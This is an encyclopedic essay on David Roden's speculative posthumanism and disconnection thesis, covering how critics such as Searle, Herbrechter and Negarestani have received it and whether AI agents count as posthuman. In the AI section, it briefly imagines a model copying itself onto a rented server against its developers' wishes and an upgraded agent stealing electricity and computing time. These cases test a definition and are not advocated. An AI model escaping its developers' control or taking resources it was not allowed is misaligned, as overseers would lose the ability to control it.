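# Reception and criticism of David Roden's speculative posthumanism

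## What Roden means by a posthuman

David Roden is a British philosopher known for speculative posthumanism, the claim that descendants of present humans could cease to be human through technical change. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he took a doctorate at Cardiff on deconstruction, the style of close reading associated with Jacques Derrida, and taught at the Open University from 2002 to 2022. He first distinguished speculative posthumanism from related positions in the article *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010). *The Disconnection Thesis* (2012), a book chapter, introduced the definition of a posthuman that his later work relies on. He published the book *Posthuman Life* in October 2014.

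Roden claims that posthumans could come about, but he neither predicts nor recommends them. Readers have often missed this, partly because several quite different doctrines have almost the same name.

### Four positions with similar names

Roden (2014) counts a philosopher as a humanist if she thinks humans differ importantly from nonhumans and supports this with a general account of human existence. His example, in the opening chapter of *Posthuman Life* (also published in Hungarian as *Humanizmus, transzhumanizmus és poszthumanizmus*, 2018), is Aristotle's claim that humans are the only living things that respond to reason. A humanist philosophy is also anthropocentric, for Roden, only if it gives humans a superlative status that most or all nonhumans lack. The observation that only humans drive cars, for instance, distinguishes humans from nonhumans without ranking them higher.

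Transhumanism is the ethical view that we should use technology to enhance human capacities. The Transhumanist Declaration of 1998, a typical statement of this view, defends a moral right to extend one's mental and physical capacities by technical means. Roden regards transhumanist values as largely humanist. Transhumanists prize reason, autonomy and creativity, as older humanists did, and hope that technology will cultivate them better than education and politics have.

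Critical posthumanism is a movement in the humanities that attacks the idea of the human as a unified, rational and central subject. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles, for instance, argues that the picture of people as autonomous agents exercising their will applied, at best, to people with enough wealth, power and leisure to see themselves that way. She scorns plans to upload minds to computers because she thinks they revive Descartes's separation of mind from body.

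Speculative posthumanists make a metaphysical claim about what sorts of being there could be. For example, Roden takes from the computer scientist Vernor Vinge's writing on a technological singularity the idea that a superintelligent machine might have no awareness of itself as a lasting subject of experience. In *Post-singularity entities in film and tv*, Roden (2015) distinguishes speculative posthumanists, who oppose human-centred thinking about where technology may lead, from critical posthumanists, who find human-centred thinking in modern philosophy and intellectual life at large.

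A person can hold one of these positions without the other. An advocate of enhancement may think posthumans are a fantasy, and someone who takes the possibility of posthumans seriously may dread them.

Not everyone accepts Roden's classification. Herbrechter (2026), in *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, reserves the word "posthumanism" for the continuing critique of humanism and uses "transhumanism" for visions of technology superseding the human. Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, had already called the conflation of his view with transhumanism "an egregious mistake". The disagreement is partly about labels and partly about whether a person can discuss technological successors without wishing for them. Roden is surely right that a person can.

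Sympathetic readers blur Roden's distinctions too. John Danaher of University College Cork, in a 2015 piece for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), praised the four-way distinction for clearing up his own confusion. But he defines a humanist as anyone who privileges humans over other forms of life, which combines what Roden defines separately as humanism and anthropocentrism. Danaher also describes speculative posthumanists as committed to the idea that our successors could be radically alien. Roden believes this, but he argues for it separately and does not include it in his definition of a posthuman.

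### Alteration and enhancement

In the 2012 chapter, Roden says that our descendants would cease to be human through "a history of technical alteration". Most writers on the subject would have said "enhancement" instead of "alteration". The transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as health, cognition or emotional life, that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology.

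In *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2011) prefers a neutral word to Bostrom's "enhancement", which suggests that posthumans would have more of something we already have. The neutral word presupposes no common measure of human and posthuman capacities. Roden maintains this objection while accepting the ethicist Allen Buchanan's point that enhancing a capacity only makes it work more effectively and doesn't necessarily give its owner a better life. Buchanan's point is a reasonable defence of Bostrom's wording, since it shows that "enhancement" implies less of a moral judgement than it seems to.

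In one of Roden's two cases, people come to share "non-symbolic workspaces", a technology that lets them think together richly without language. Their language falls out of use, and they lose the capacity to hold beliefs and desires that a sentence could express. They have lost a central human capacity and gained one for which we have no concept.

The other case is the Borg, the cyborg collective in *Star Trek*. The collective's great cognitive power and technical skill come from the interaction of closely networked drones, each of which has lost its personal capacity for reflection and agency. Bostrom associates posthumanity with the flourishing of personal reflection and agency, yet the Borg look like a conceivable kind of posthuman life.

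The Borg may be a weaker counterexample to Bostrom's account than Roden supposes. Bostrom requires only one capacity far beyond ours, and the collective, taken as one being, plainly has at least that. The workspace case is harder for Bostrom's account to accommodate, since it's unclear what scale would show that these thinkers have more cognition than we do and not just a different kind. Routledge's page for *Posthuman Life* describes Roden's complaint as being that the enhancement debate "projects a human face onto an empty screen."

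Roden acknowledges that neutrality has a drawback. If any alteration counts, a technical process that left our descendants with far less than human capacities might seem to produce posthumans too. His answer depends on what he thinks an altered being has to do to stop being human.

### The Wide Human and its descendants

Roden distinguishes the narrow human, the biological species *Homo sapiens*, from the Wide Human, the system that biological humans form with their technologies, institutions and domesticated animals. The wide sense is the relevant one for defining a posthuman. An entity belongs to the Wide Human for as long as it depends on the system to keep functioning and contributes to its operations. A mobile phone, for example, is human only in the wide sense, whereas a person is human in both.

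People and the systems they build depend on each other. Cities and financial markets need people to operate and maintain them, much as an animal needs its vital organs. People in turn owe their most distinctive achievements to tools and methods they were not born with. To multiply large numbers, for example, they have to learn a numeral system and a routine. Roden thinks this relationship goes back to our origins. In his example, dairy farming favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood, so early herders unwittingly changed the bodies of their descendants.

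Read strictly, the definition of membership in the Wide Human is circular, because it refers to the Wide Human itself. The natural fix is to start with biological humans, add whatever is mutually dependent with them in this way, then add whatever is mutually dependent with the enlarged system, and so on. Roden's examples fit that reading.

Posthumans might come from any corner of this system, so he needs a notion of descent that goes beyond having children. He defines a wide descendant recursively, in the way a mathematician might define "ancestor" from "parent":

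- Anything that results from a technically mediated process caused by a part of the Wide Human is a wide descendant. The part may be biological, technological or a mixture.
- Anything that results from a technically mediated process caused by a wide descendant is also a wide descendant.

A genetically modified child qualifies, and so do an artificial intelligence that engineers build and a second one that the first designs without them. None of them needs to be human in either the narrow or the wide sense.

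With this in hand Roden can state the disconnection thesis. A wide descendant is posthuman if and only if it satisfies one of two conditions:

- It has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration.
- It is a wide descendant of a being that has ceased to belong in this way.

The second condition covers later generations. Suppose some machines break away from the Wide Human and build others. The new machines never belonged to it, so they cannot have *ceased* to belong, and without the second condition they would, absurdly, not count as posthuman.

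It does have an odd result of its own, since one of these later machines would remain posthuman because of its ancestry even if it took a job in a human city and came to depend on it. Roden's 2018 version seems to avoid this by defining a posthuman as something that originated in the Wide Human, or whose ancestors did, but that "now acts outside of it".

Roden changed what he meant by "the disconnection thesis." In the 2011 abstract, it stood for the possibility that posthuman lives might be inaccessible to human understanding or values. By 2012 it had become the test of membership just described, and Roden was saying explicitly that disconnection leaves open what posthumans are like. They might be baffling or fairly easy to talk to.

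### Why only agents count

Under the thesis, a toothbrush belongs to the Wide Human and is not posthuman, because people make it and it serves a purpose for them.

Roden's domesticated animal is a pet pig, which belongs for the same sort of reason. The pig becomes more interesting if it escapes and learns to live in the woods. Roden likes to call posthumans "feral", but an ordinary feral pig would not be one. It has left the system by getting through a fence, and the thesis requires that technical alteration be what took it out. (A pig engineered so that it could thrive without us might be another matter.)

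An abandoned phone is a harder case, because it once served a human purpose and no longer does. If losing its function were enough for a thing to leave the Wide Human, discarded machines would count as posthuman. Roden rules this out by stipulating that only agents can disconnect. Hulks, ruins and discarded phones do nothing on their own account once people have finished with them, so they are not posthuman.

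A robot is part of the Wide Human, just as the toothbrush is, as long as its existence depends on the functions it performs for people. If technical changes allow it to find its own energy, repair itself, and act on purposes no human has set, it becomes an independent agent outside the system and is therefore posthuman. It does not have to be conscious or more intelligent than humans to qualify.

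In *Posthuman Life*, Roden's minimal test for agency, which the robot passes and the phone fails, is functional autonomy. This is a system's capacity to maintain itself by using its surroundings while becoming useful in turn to other things. It comes in degrees. Arthritis reduces it, and getting fitter or learning a skill increases it. Functional autonomy is necessary for being posthuman but not sufficient, since a pet pig has plenty of it and still belongs to the Wide Human.

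On this account, descendants with less than human capacities would probably stay within the system, because they would be unlikely to manage on their own. Roden does not rule out exceptions.

Kasper Raus, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that this account of agency is far from the traditional one, which involved thought, reflection or the attribution of value. Even a non-living thing could qualify as an agent. Raus would have liked more on the difference between an agent and a moral agent, since a posthuman might well be an agent without being a moral one. The request is fair, because an ethics built on Roden's thesis would need to address that difference, even though the thesis itself does not.

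### Doing without a human essence

The obvious way to define posthumans would be as descendants of humans who have lost the essence of humanity, a property that every human must have. If humans are necessarily rational, for example, a descendant that stopped being rational would no longer be human. Roden admits that this definition would be convenient for ethics, because we could judge each route to posthumanity by what was lost.

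Roden thinks we can do without the idea of a human essence. He argues that essences play no part in our best scientific explanations of how living things, technologies and societies came about. In 2018 he said that if there is an essential human nature, "nobody knows what it is."

Roden models his account of the posthuman on biological species. Many philosophers of biology hold that a species is an individual, meaning a single historical thing spread across space and time, with organisms as its parts. On the biologist Ernst Mayr's account, two species of sexually reproducing animals are separate because their populations do not interbreed. A new species can form when part of a population becomes isolated, and nobody has to identify an essence that the old species has and the new one lacks. Roden treats the Wide Human as an individual of this kind, with languages, tools and institutions among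 its parts as well as organisms, and becoming posthuman means splitting off from it.

The bioethicist Nicholas Agar had already applied Mayr's test directly, proposing that posthumans would appear when radical enhancement created a barrier to breeding with everyone else. Roden objects that laboratories can move genes across species boundaries and that machines have no breeding population. He borrows only the general pattern of separation from biology. The barrier might be an incompatible way of thinking rather than incompatible sexual organs. Beings who no longer thought in anything like sentences might be unable to take part in our society, or we in theirs. Such a split could be gradual and partial, with some individuals still able to converse across it.

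Raus finds the reply to essentialist critics convincing, and it is hard to disagree. Roden does not have to win the general argument against essences, because even if humans have one, one could still ask whether a given being had left the Wide Human.

### How much would a posthuman share with us?

The thesis restricts posthumans to agents, so how strange they could be depends on what counts as an agent. Under *bounded* posthumanism, any posthuman agent must share some basic feature with us, such as answering to reasons or using language. Roden's example is the philosopher Daryl Wennemann, who equates true agency with personhood and holds that a person must be able to belong to a moral community. Wennemann's posthumans could be robots with very odd bodies, but they would be social and arguably able to talk. Under *unbounded* posthumanism, nobody can know in advance that posthuman agents must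 share any such feature with us. Roden defends this view with arguments about the limits of self-knowledge and interpretation.

In *The King of Weird Futures*, published on Utopia or Dystopia, Rick Searle admires the book's clarity but thinks it leads Roden "a bridge (philosophically) too far". He points out that it is nearly impossible to separate humanity from technology. If the edge of the system is that blurred, leaving it may not be the right test of having ceased to be human.

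Roden's theory may also remain anthropocentric, because it sorts all future agents by their relation to us. He conceded in 2018 that his later arguments threaten to turn the Wide Human into "just another reification of 'us'".

Roden holds that we ought to assess the posthumans we may create, but that we may be unable to assess them. He calls this the posthuman impasse. In practice, Raus argues, precaution requires some control over the process, but we may not recognise the technologies that lead to posthumans until they have already done so.

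## The disconnection thesis in writing on the singularity and AI

### Vinge's argument and Roden's weaker claim

Roden wrote his 2012 chapter in response to Vinge's prediction, in *The coming technological Singularity* (1993), that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Vinge based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought the intelligence might be artificial, but that computers and their users might also become so closely linked that the users counted as superhumanly intelligent, or that biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

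As Roden sets out the argument, if people build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves, it can design a better one, which can design a better one still, and the amount of intelligence on the planet might grow exponentially without limit. This works only if the method of producing intelligence is "extendible", meaning that improving the method yields better minds. Roden borrows a counterexample from the philosopher David Chalmers: sex produces human-level intelligence, but better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Vinge concluded that human dominion over the planet would end, and the nearest precedent he could find was the rise of humankind.

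Roden keeps Vinge's idea that something nonhuman might succeed us, but doesn't tie it to self-improving intelligence, since posthumans might arise in other ways. He argues that this makes speculative posthumanism weaker than Vinge's claim, "and thus more plausible". The people in Roden's example who come to think together without language need not be any cleverer than we are. He also argues from evolution. Natural selection has produced new forms of life before, including us, and nothing seems special about the present period, so it would be surprising if biology and technology never produced anything comparably new.

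The first argument is sound, because a claim that allows many routes is at least as likely as a claim that requires one of them. It also protects Roden from much criticism. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, for example, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that artificial agents will grow in general intelligence by repeatedly improving themselves. Roden could accept all of Thorstad's arguments without weakening his own claim. However, a claim with no date and no mechanism is very hard to test.

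The argument from evolution is looser. Natural selection shows that new kinds of creature appear, but not that they appear through technical alteration or then live apart from the system that made them. Since Roden claims only that this could happen, he may not need a stronger argument.

Roden's claim may not be strictly weaker than Vinge's. Early in the chapter, Roden describes speculative posthumanism loosely, as the idea that our technology might generate forms of life very alien to us, which does follow from Vinge's forecast. Later he makes departure from the Wide Human the test of whether something is posthuman. A vastly intelligent machine that kept running in a data centre, with human technicians replacing its parts, might bring about Vinge's singularity without passing that test.

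### The *Singularity Hypotheses* volume

Roden's chapter appeared in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a Springer collection whose editors, Eden, Moor and colleagues, wanted to turn talk of the singularity into "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture". His chapter mostly addresses one of the fifteen questions they put to contributors, which was how different from us we should expect our posthuman descendants to be.

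Roden's essay fit awkwardly in the book. The editors put it in the part on superintelligent posthumans who come about through enhancement, although his posthumans may be machines and need not be enhanced or superintelligent. They also held that an essay concerns the singularity if and only if it deals with both accelerating change and a discontinuity in history, a definition that Thorstad later borrowed. Roden deals with a discontinuity but not with acceleration. He allows that some of our descendants might leave the Wide Human gradually, and slowly compared with a human lifetime.

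The editors' overview summarizes the chapter in two sentences. They write that Roden "worries that the biological moral heritage of humanity may disappear entirely" after superintelligent intellects emerge, and that such agents may have new features that nobody could predict from their evolutionary history. The second point is a fair summary. The first ties his argument to superintelligence, which he had deliberately avoided relying on, and the editors don't mention the disconnection thesis itself.

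No one replied to Roden in *The Singularity Hypothesis* either. The table of contents on co-editor Eric Steinhart's website lists at least one commentary for seventeen of the nineteen essays that follow the overview. The exceptions are Roden's chapter and one by Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox, who argue that human-like minds fill only a small part of the space of possible minds, an idea close to Roden's. Vinge commented on three essays in the sceptical part of the book, but not on Roden's chapter, which begins with Vinge's argument.

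### Searle's objection

In his review on Utopia or Dystopia, Rick Searle says he sees no reason why something that has split off from the Wide Human should turn out stranger than something that develops inside it. He compares the thesis to Darwin's realisation in the Galápagos that an island population cut off from its parent species can diverge from it quickly. But Searle argues that modern technology develops rapidly, continuously and all over the world at once, and that a separate enclave, even one far out in space, would lack the Wide Human's ability to take something disruptive and spread it until it transforms everything.

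What we should look out for, he thinks, is more like a "phase change", a sudden change of the whole. He compares it to the Cambrian explosion, when many new kinds of animal appeared in a geologically short time, and to life's first move from the sea onto land. It would resemble Vinge's singularity, though it might come from a direction nobody anticipated. (Life's move onto land arguably suits Roden better than Searle, since plenty of life stayed in the sea.)

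This is a sensible forecast and may well be right, but Roden never forecast the opposite. His thesis leaves open what posthumans would be like, and he expected the Wide Human to supply the conditions for them to emerge. The island comparison also reverses his order of events. On an island, isolation comes first and the differences follow. In Roden's account, technical change makes some beings different while they are still inside the system, and they separate because they can no longer take part in our society or no longer need it. All the leverage Searle describes could help produce those initial differences.

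Searle's alternative causes more trouble for the definition than his island does. Suppose everyone on Earth takes up Roden's non-linguistic way of thinking within a generation, our machines and institutions adapt, and language dies out. Nobody has left the Wide Human, so by Roden's test nobody is posthuman. If half the population had refused, the other half might well have split off and become posthuman, with exactly the same minds as in the first case. It is odd that whether a person has ceased to be human should depend on whether other people changed too.

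Roden could reply that Searle's phase change would be a revolution within the Wide Human, which is how he describes the shift from hunting and gathering to settled life. His comparison of disconnection with the splitting of species supports this reply. He could add that if the change left no biological humans at all, the Wide Human would have ended and the survivors would be outside it. But "posthuman" would then refer only to separation, and calling something posthuman would not show how strange the future could be. Searle similarly holds that real strangeness requires our kinds of thought, science and social organisation to be only a few among many possible kinds, and that could be true whether or not anything ever disconnects.

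Searle has shown that the disconnection thesis covers only some of the futures in which people would ordinarily be said to have stopped being human, but he has not refuted it as a definition.

### Does any AI system qualify?

Roden thought in 2012 that the artificial intelligence of the time did not qualify as posthuman, because people had to build and maintain it and other human artefacts had to power it.

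His verdict still holds for the AI agents of 2026, though the word "autonomous" makes this easy to miss. Engineers call an agent autonomous when it can carry out a long task without someone approving each step, whereas Roden's kind of independence concerns what keeps the agent in existence. An agent that writes software unsupervised for a week still runs on chips that people made, in a building that people power and cool. A model that copied itself onto a rented server against its developers' wishes would have escaped their control, but it would still be inside the Wide Human. As businesses come to rely on AI agents, the agents belong more firmly to the Wide Human, since membership consists in this sort of mutual dependence.

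Other writers have drawn different conclusions from similar facts. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) starts from the premise that AI systems are physical things that humans create and that need energy to keep going, and concludes that it is rational to unplug a machine that seems sentient. For Roden, this dependence places a machine within the Wide Human but leaves its moral standing open. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) conclude that large language models fall short of being agents. Roden might count them as agents, because his test of functional autonomy is less demanding than most, but they would still belong to the Wide Human, which can include agents.

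A harder case is an imaginary agent that sells its work, keeps the money and rents its own servers. Nobody owns it or sets its goals, but it still needs power stations that people operate and, because servers wear out, factories where people make chips. To belong to the Wide Human, a thing must both depend on it and contribute to it. This agent does both, much as a self-employed person does, so it isn't posthuman, even if it is far more intelligent than its customers. It still wouldn't be posthuman if it bought the power company, as long as the company's staff were human.

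Suppose that an upgrade leads the agent to stop working for customers and steal its electricity and computing time instead. It still depends on the Wide Human but no longer contributes to it. Taken literally, the definition places the agent outside this system, and because a technical change caused this, the agent is posthuman. But Roden also says that a part of the system goes feral by "acquiring the capacity for independent functioning and replication". The agent lacks that capacity, so by this statement it is not posthuman.

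The second reading is surely closer to what Roden means, since otherwise a parasitic program could become posthuman just by being useless to us. He could repair the definition by dropping the requirement to contribute, so that anything dependent on the human system would count as part of it. Urban rats would then count too, since they live off us without helping, but that seems a minor drawback.

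It remains unclear how much independence disconnection requires. No organism is independent of everything around it, and Roden accepts that disconnection may be partial. One reasonable test is whether the system could keep going if people stopped cooperating with it. Machines that ran their own mines, power plants and chip factories would pass this test.

Under Roden's definition, the obstacle to an AI becoming posthuman is largely its dependence on human industry. A population of fairly unintelligent robots that could power, repair and copy themselves would be posthuman, while a superintelligence in a rented data centre would not. Vinge's account of the singularity is very different, since it centres on superhuman intelligence. Roden's definition is also a poor warning sign of dangerous AI, because a system could do enormous harm while depending on humans completely.

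### Who has taken up Roden's ideas

Futurists and technology writers noticed Roden early. On 25 October 2014, in the month *Posthuman Life* came out, he presented ideas from the book at a London Futurists event at Birkbeck College and took questions. The Open University's *How human will posthumans be?* (2014), a short notice of the event, mentions a video recording but does not describe the audience's response.

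In a piece for the IEET the following year, Danaher admires the way Roden combines transhumanism and AI with Kant, pragmatism and phenomenology, and calls it valuable to map the weirder possible futures. His own example is a Borg-like society that does away with much of what humanists prize in the present one. But he uses Roden mainly to clarify terminology, and does not assess the disconnection thesis. Searle cites him on the terminology.

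Two searches of the preprint server arXiv, one limited to work from 2025 onwards, and one web search for Roden's name and thesis found no work in AI ethics that cites him. Such searches can easily miss books and paywalled articles, so such work may still exist.

Two recent papers do not cite Roden, though one might expect them to. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, use posthumanist theory to argue that people can have moral obligations in their dealings with AI systems whether or not the systems are conscious. They draw on the posthumanist theorists Hayles, Rosi Braidotti and Donna Haraway, and cite Danaher's later work on the moral status of robots. Thomas (2025), in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, contrasts transhumanists, who look to technology to overcome every human limit, with critical posthumanists, who stress our dependence on one another and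 on the environment. He cites Vinge's 1993 essay.

This probably does little harm to Pasandi and Pasandi's argument. One of their main cases is Replika, a companion chatbot that many users became deeply attached to. People keep such a chatbot running because of what it does for them, so it clearly falls within the Wide Human, and Roden's definition doesn't help in deciding how to treat it. The same is true of Braidotti's *Posthuman Ethics for AI* (2025), which is about regulation and the concentrated power of technology companies.

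Thomas might have gained more from Roden's work. He associates talk of posthuman successors with people who long for them, and contrasts those people with critical posthumanists. Roden fits neither group neatly. He argued in 2012 that we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman because we cannot evaluate posthuman lives until some exist, but he did not promise that those lives would be better than ours.

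## Whether unbounded posthumanism escapes anthropocentrism

To defend unbounded posthumanism, Roden has to show that the usual reasons for denying in advance that agents quite unlike us are possible are bad, but he doesn't have to prove that such agents are possible. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, he disputes the reasons that philosophers have drawn from reflection on experience and from the social character of thought. He also describes an imaginary creature to suggest how far an agent could differ from humans.

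### Dark phenomenology

Phenomenologists such as Edmund Husserl and Maurice Merleau-Ponty studied experience from the first-person point of view and thought they could find in it the conditions for having a world at all. The standard example is time, which we seem to experience as a continuous flow into the future. Many philosophers have held that nobody could experience objects without that flow. If these philosophers are right, any posthuman that has a world shares our sense of time.

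Roden's reply starts from what he calls dark phenomena, which are contents or structures of experience that a person can have while understanding little or nothing about them. For example, we can see very fine differences of colour but can't hold them in memory. Roden argues that our experience of time is also dark. It seems continuous, but to know that it is, a person would have to examine it at ever finer grain, beyond the limits of human attention and memory. So if our experience of time has the structure that gives us a world, we can't discover that structure just by having the experience. And if we don't know what gives us a world, we can't justifiably say that every other agent needs the same thing.

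The argument from dark phenomena works well against anyone who relies on introspection alone, but minds can be studied in other ways. Psychologists might establish the fine structure of experienced time by experiment. A philosopher might argue, from the concept of an object, that anything able to keep track of objects must remember and anticipate. Dark phenomena don't show that these attempts would fail.

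### The interpreter argument

Many philosophers distrust introspection and look for agency in public life instead. Wennemann, for example, ties agency to membership of a moral community. The American philosopher Robert Brandom holds that thought itself depends on shared norms.

There is a good case for this. A woman who believes that it is raining can be wrong, and can see that she was wrong when she steps into a dry street. This is possible only if her belief is subject to some standard beyond what she is disposed to do. A practice in which people ask one another for reasons and correct one another seems to supply that standard. If a creature were subject to no standard, its inner states could still cause its behaviour, but it is hard to see how any of them could be true or false. On this view, the creature would not be thinking, however impressive its behaviour.

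Roden argues that such accounts are incomplete by their own lights:

1. A social practice is more than a regularity in behaviour, since some performances in it are correct and others are mistakes.
2. Anyone who explains agency by social practice must therefore say when behaviour is open to this sort of assessment.
3. The most plausible answer is that behaviour is open to assessment when a competent interpreter would judge it to be.
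4. An interpreter who can make such judgements is already an agent.
5. The social account therefore explains the agency of the participants by presupposing an interpreter whose agency it leaves unexplained.

If Roden is right, we don't know what a competent interpreter has to be like, so we don't know that it has to be like us.

A defender of Brandom would probably reject the third step. She could say that the participants assess each other, without any further interpreter. Her account would be circular, since it explains agents by their dealings with other agents, but it might still be illuminating if she never meant to reduce agency to something simpler. However, the bounded posthumanist needs a reason to think that every possible agent takes part in a practice like ours, and an account that describes our practice from the inside does not obviously provide one.

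Roden also points out that the social view excludes almost all nonhuman animals from agency. The rationalist can reply that animals are agents in some lesser sense, but then posthumans might be too, and the disconnection thesis requires only that lesser kind of agency.

### Hyperplastic agents

Roden calls an agent hyperplastic if it can make arbitrarily fine changes to its own body or structure without losing the ability to make more. To argue that we couldn't interpret such an agent, he has to assume, as many philosophers do, that mental life depends on the physical state of the body, but that nobody can reduce the mental to the physical or infer either from the other.

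Such an agent might know exactly what physical effects altering part of itself will have. Given the assumption, it still couldn't work out from them what it will believe or want afterwards. It couldn't even rule out that the change will delete a particular belief, such as that Lima is the capital of Peru. The concepts of belief, desire and intention would therefore be useless to it in planning changes to itself. Because we use those concepts to make sense of one another, Roden concludes that we could make no sense of a hyperplastic. He compares it to the Shoggoths, the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction.

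The conclusion doesn't quite follow. A creature with no use for the *concept* of belief might still have beliefs, as a dog may believe its dinner is coming. We might also interpret a hyperplastic by watching what it does, since we interpret each other this way, without examining neurons. Roden had discussed a premise that would help him here in his 2010 article. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody can have beliefs without grasping what belief is, because a believer has to understand the possibility of being mistaken. But Davidson thought this grasp requires a public language, so Roden would be relying on the tradition he opposes.

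A hyperplastic might also know more about its future than Roden allows. If mind depends on body, restoring an earlier physical state should largely restore the earlier state of mind. A hyperplastic could therefore record the states it had tried and how it had behaved in each. The record would never cover most of the new states open to it, but a cautious hyperplastic could keep to the states it had recorded and might be fairly easy to understand. How baffling a hyperplastic was would depend on how often and how drastically it changed.

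Roden allows that significant hyperplasticity may be impossible in worlds like ours, and describes the example as "salutary not demonstrative". Bounded posthumanism is false if disconnection could produce something this strange, which he hasn't shown. But bounded posthumanists claim to know that it couldn't, and it is not obvious how anyone could know that.

### Can there be an agent that nobody could recognise?

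The hyperplastic leaves the whole position open to an objection, which Roden presents as a conversation between Scylla and Charybdis, the two sea monsters of Greek myth. Scylla holds that the concept of agency covers agents we can't recognise. Charybdis finds this absurd, arguing that a concept can't cover things to which nobody could apply it, so an unrecognisable hyperplastic isn't an agent.

As a general rule about concepts, Charybdis's claim is wrong. Some prime numbers are too large for anyone ever to identify, but they are still prime because the definition of a prime does not refer to us. This defends Scylla only if agents can be defined in a similar way. Roden gave such a definition in *Posthuman Life*, where an agent needed some degree of functional autonomy, the capacity to maintain itself by using its surroundings. On that definition, an unrecognisable agent would be something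 that maintained itself in ways we never noticed. But then we would know in advance one thing that all posthumans share with us, which a thorough unbounded posthumanist should not admit. If Roden drops the definition to avoid this, it is unclear what he means by calling the hyperplastic an agent.

He answers Charybdis in another way, arguing that if agents are merely whatever our practices lead us to call agents, the concept has little authority over a future in which we and our practices may no longer exist. This is a fair point against Charybdis, but it doesn't explain what Scylla means.

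### Negarestani's attack on posthumanism

The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani turns Charybdis's thought into a theory of intelligence. According to Le's *Spirit in the Crypt* (2019), he began under the influence of Nick Land's antihumanism and later moved to a "neorationalist" philosophy of mind that draws most on Wilfrid Sellars, Brandom and Hegel. In *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, Moynihan (2019) approvingly quotes the phrase "benighted cult of posthumanism" from Negarestani's book *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018).

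Negarestani's main claim is that intelligence is necessarily linked to the intelligible. As Moynihan explains it, being intelligent means being able to get things right and improve one's judgements, which requires standards, just as a move requires a game. A description of how a system behaves cannot supply these standards, because it leaves open how the system ought to judge. Moynihan stresses that this is a distinction between two uses of language and does not require belief in supernatural entities. A mind also has to earn its standing. The book follows an imaginary infant AI, Kanzi, which reaches maturity through education, and Negarestani expects human-level AI to emerge only among several interacting agents.

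In *The Inhuman*, Negarestani (2022) argues that the capacity to determine and revise themselves distinguishes humans and commits us to reshaping what we are. He is therefore not defending the human form as it is now. He and Roden could agree that our descendants may look and live unlike anything now on Earth, but they would disagree about whether those descendants could stop answering to reasons and still be intelligent.

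Negarestani also warns that people who discard what is nontrivial about humans will preserve the trivial parts in their idea of general intelligence. This warning applies well to functional autonomy. Once Roden has set aside reasons and language, his minimal agent is something that maintains itself, as both humans and bacteria do, so he has replaced a standard modelled on persons with one modelled on organisms.

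But reflection on human judgement does not sufficiently support Negarestani's own claim that intelligence requires responsiveness to reasons. If the claim is true by definition, Roden can use another word for powerful, self-directed systems that lack this responsiveness, and the definition does not make such systems any less possible. If it is meant as a discovery about all minds, human judgement is a very small sample to base it on.

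It isn't clear that Negarestani names Roden or has him in mind. Moynihan traces the attitude Negarestani attacks back to J. G. Hamann, who criticised Kant in the 1780s, and Le's subtitle sets Negarestani against Land. It is safer to treat this as a dispute between positions than as a reply to Roden.

### The dispute with critical posthumanists

Critical posthumanists share Roden's dislike of anthropocentrism. Herbrechter (2025), in *Preface*, describes posthumanism as playing with the idea of "postanthropocentrism", a worldview in which humanity is no longer central, and Roden could accept that description of his own work. But, as Searle explains in his Utopia or Dystopia review, speculative posthumanists go beyond scepticism and try to imagine what experience, thought and moral reasoning might be like without a human model.

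Herbrechter has little interest in whatever might supersede humans, since his subject is humanism. In the 2026 essay, he treats posthuman figures such as cyborgs and androids as projections of human desires and anxieties. In *Introduction*, he sets aside the question of whether posthumans are ever likely to exist, for political reasons. He doesn't want people to discount their own role when climate change calls for responsible human action, and he distrusts speculation about the future partly because financial capitalism also depends on speculation.

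Roden had answered a bolder version of this view in 2010. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that humans are "natural-born cyborgs" whose minds have always extended into tools, symbols and institutions. Clark thinks a world of wired humans would be one more step in this process, and that anyone who appreciates this will stop believing in a posthuman future. Roden accepts that human minds extend in this way but rejects Clark's conclusion. He argues that Clark, Hayles and others may have discredited the idea of a timeless human nature, but ordinary human minds still share abilities that our history with technology has produced. One of these may be thinking in sentences, which seems to depend on public language.

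Further technical change could undo what earlier technical change produced. Roden's example is again people who begin to think together without language. He bases their medium on work by the computer scientist Brian MacLennan, who describes systems of continuous images in which every slight variation carries meaning. Such a system has no alphabet of distinct symbols but could have its own counterpart of grammar. Thoughts in this medium might not be translatable into sentences. So a critic of humanism can't rule out real nonhuman successors, only deny that we can describe them beforehand.

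That is a good reply to Clark, but it has less force against Herbrechter, who doesn't deny the possibility. He says that the danger of AI or biotechnology developing a "life" of its own "certainly exists", and blames the people and companies pushing for it. He also calls the future radically unknowable and "monstrous", in language close to Roden's. They disagree mostly about what deserves attention. Herbrechter may be right that humanism is the more urgent subject, but if the danger is real, somebody ought to think about what it might lead to.

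Herbrechter doesn't name Roden in the 2026 essay. Roden's article names Hayles and Clark, so the engagement here runs mostly one way.

### The exchange over Laruelle

Roden's criticism of the French philosopher François Laruelle drew a reply that named him. Laruelle's "non-philosophy" treats philosophical systems as raw material and suspends their claim to make sense of reality as a whole. He introduces "the Real" by axiom, as something that no thought can grasp, although all thinking takes place within it. Roden found this a useful model for his own term "disconnection", which he wanted to get its content from what happens rather than from a theory laid down in advance.

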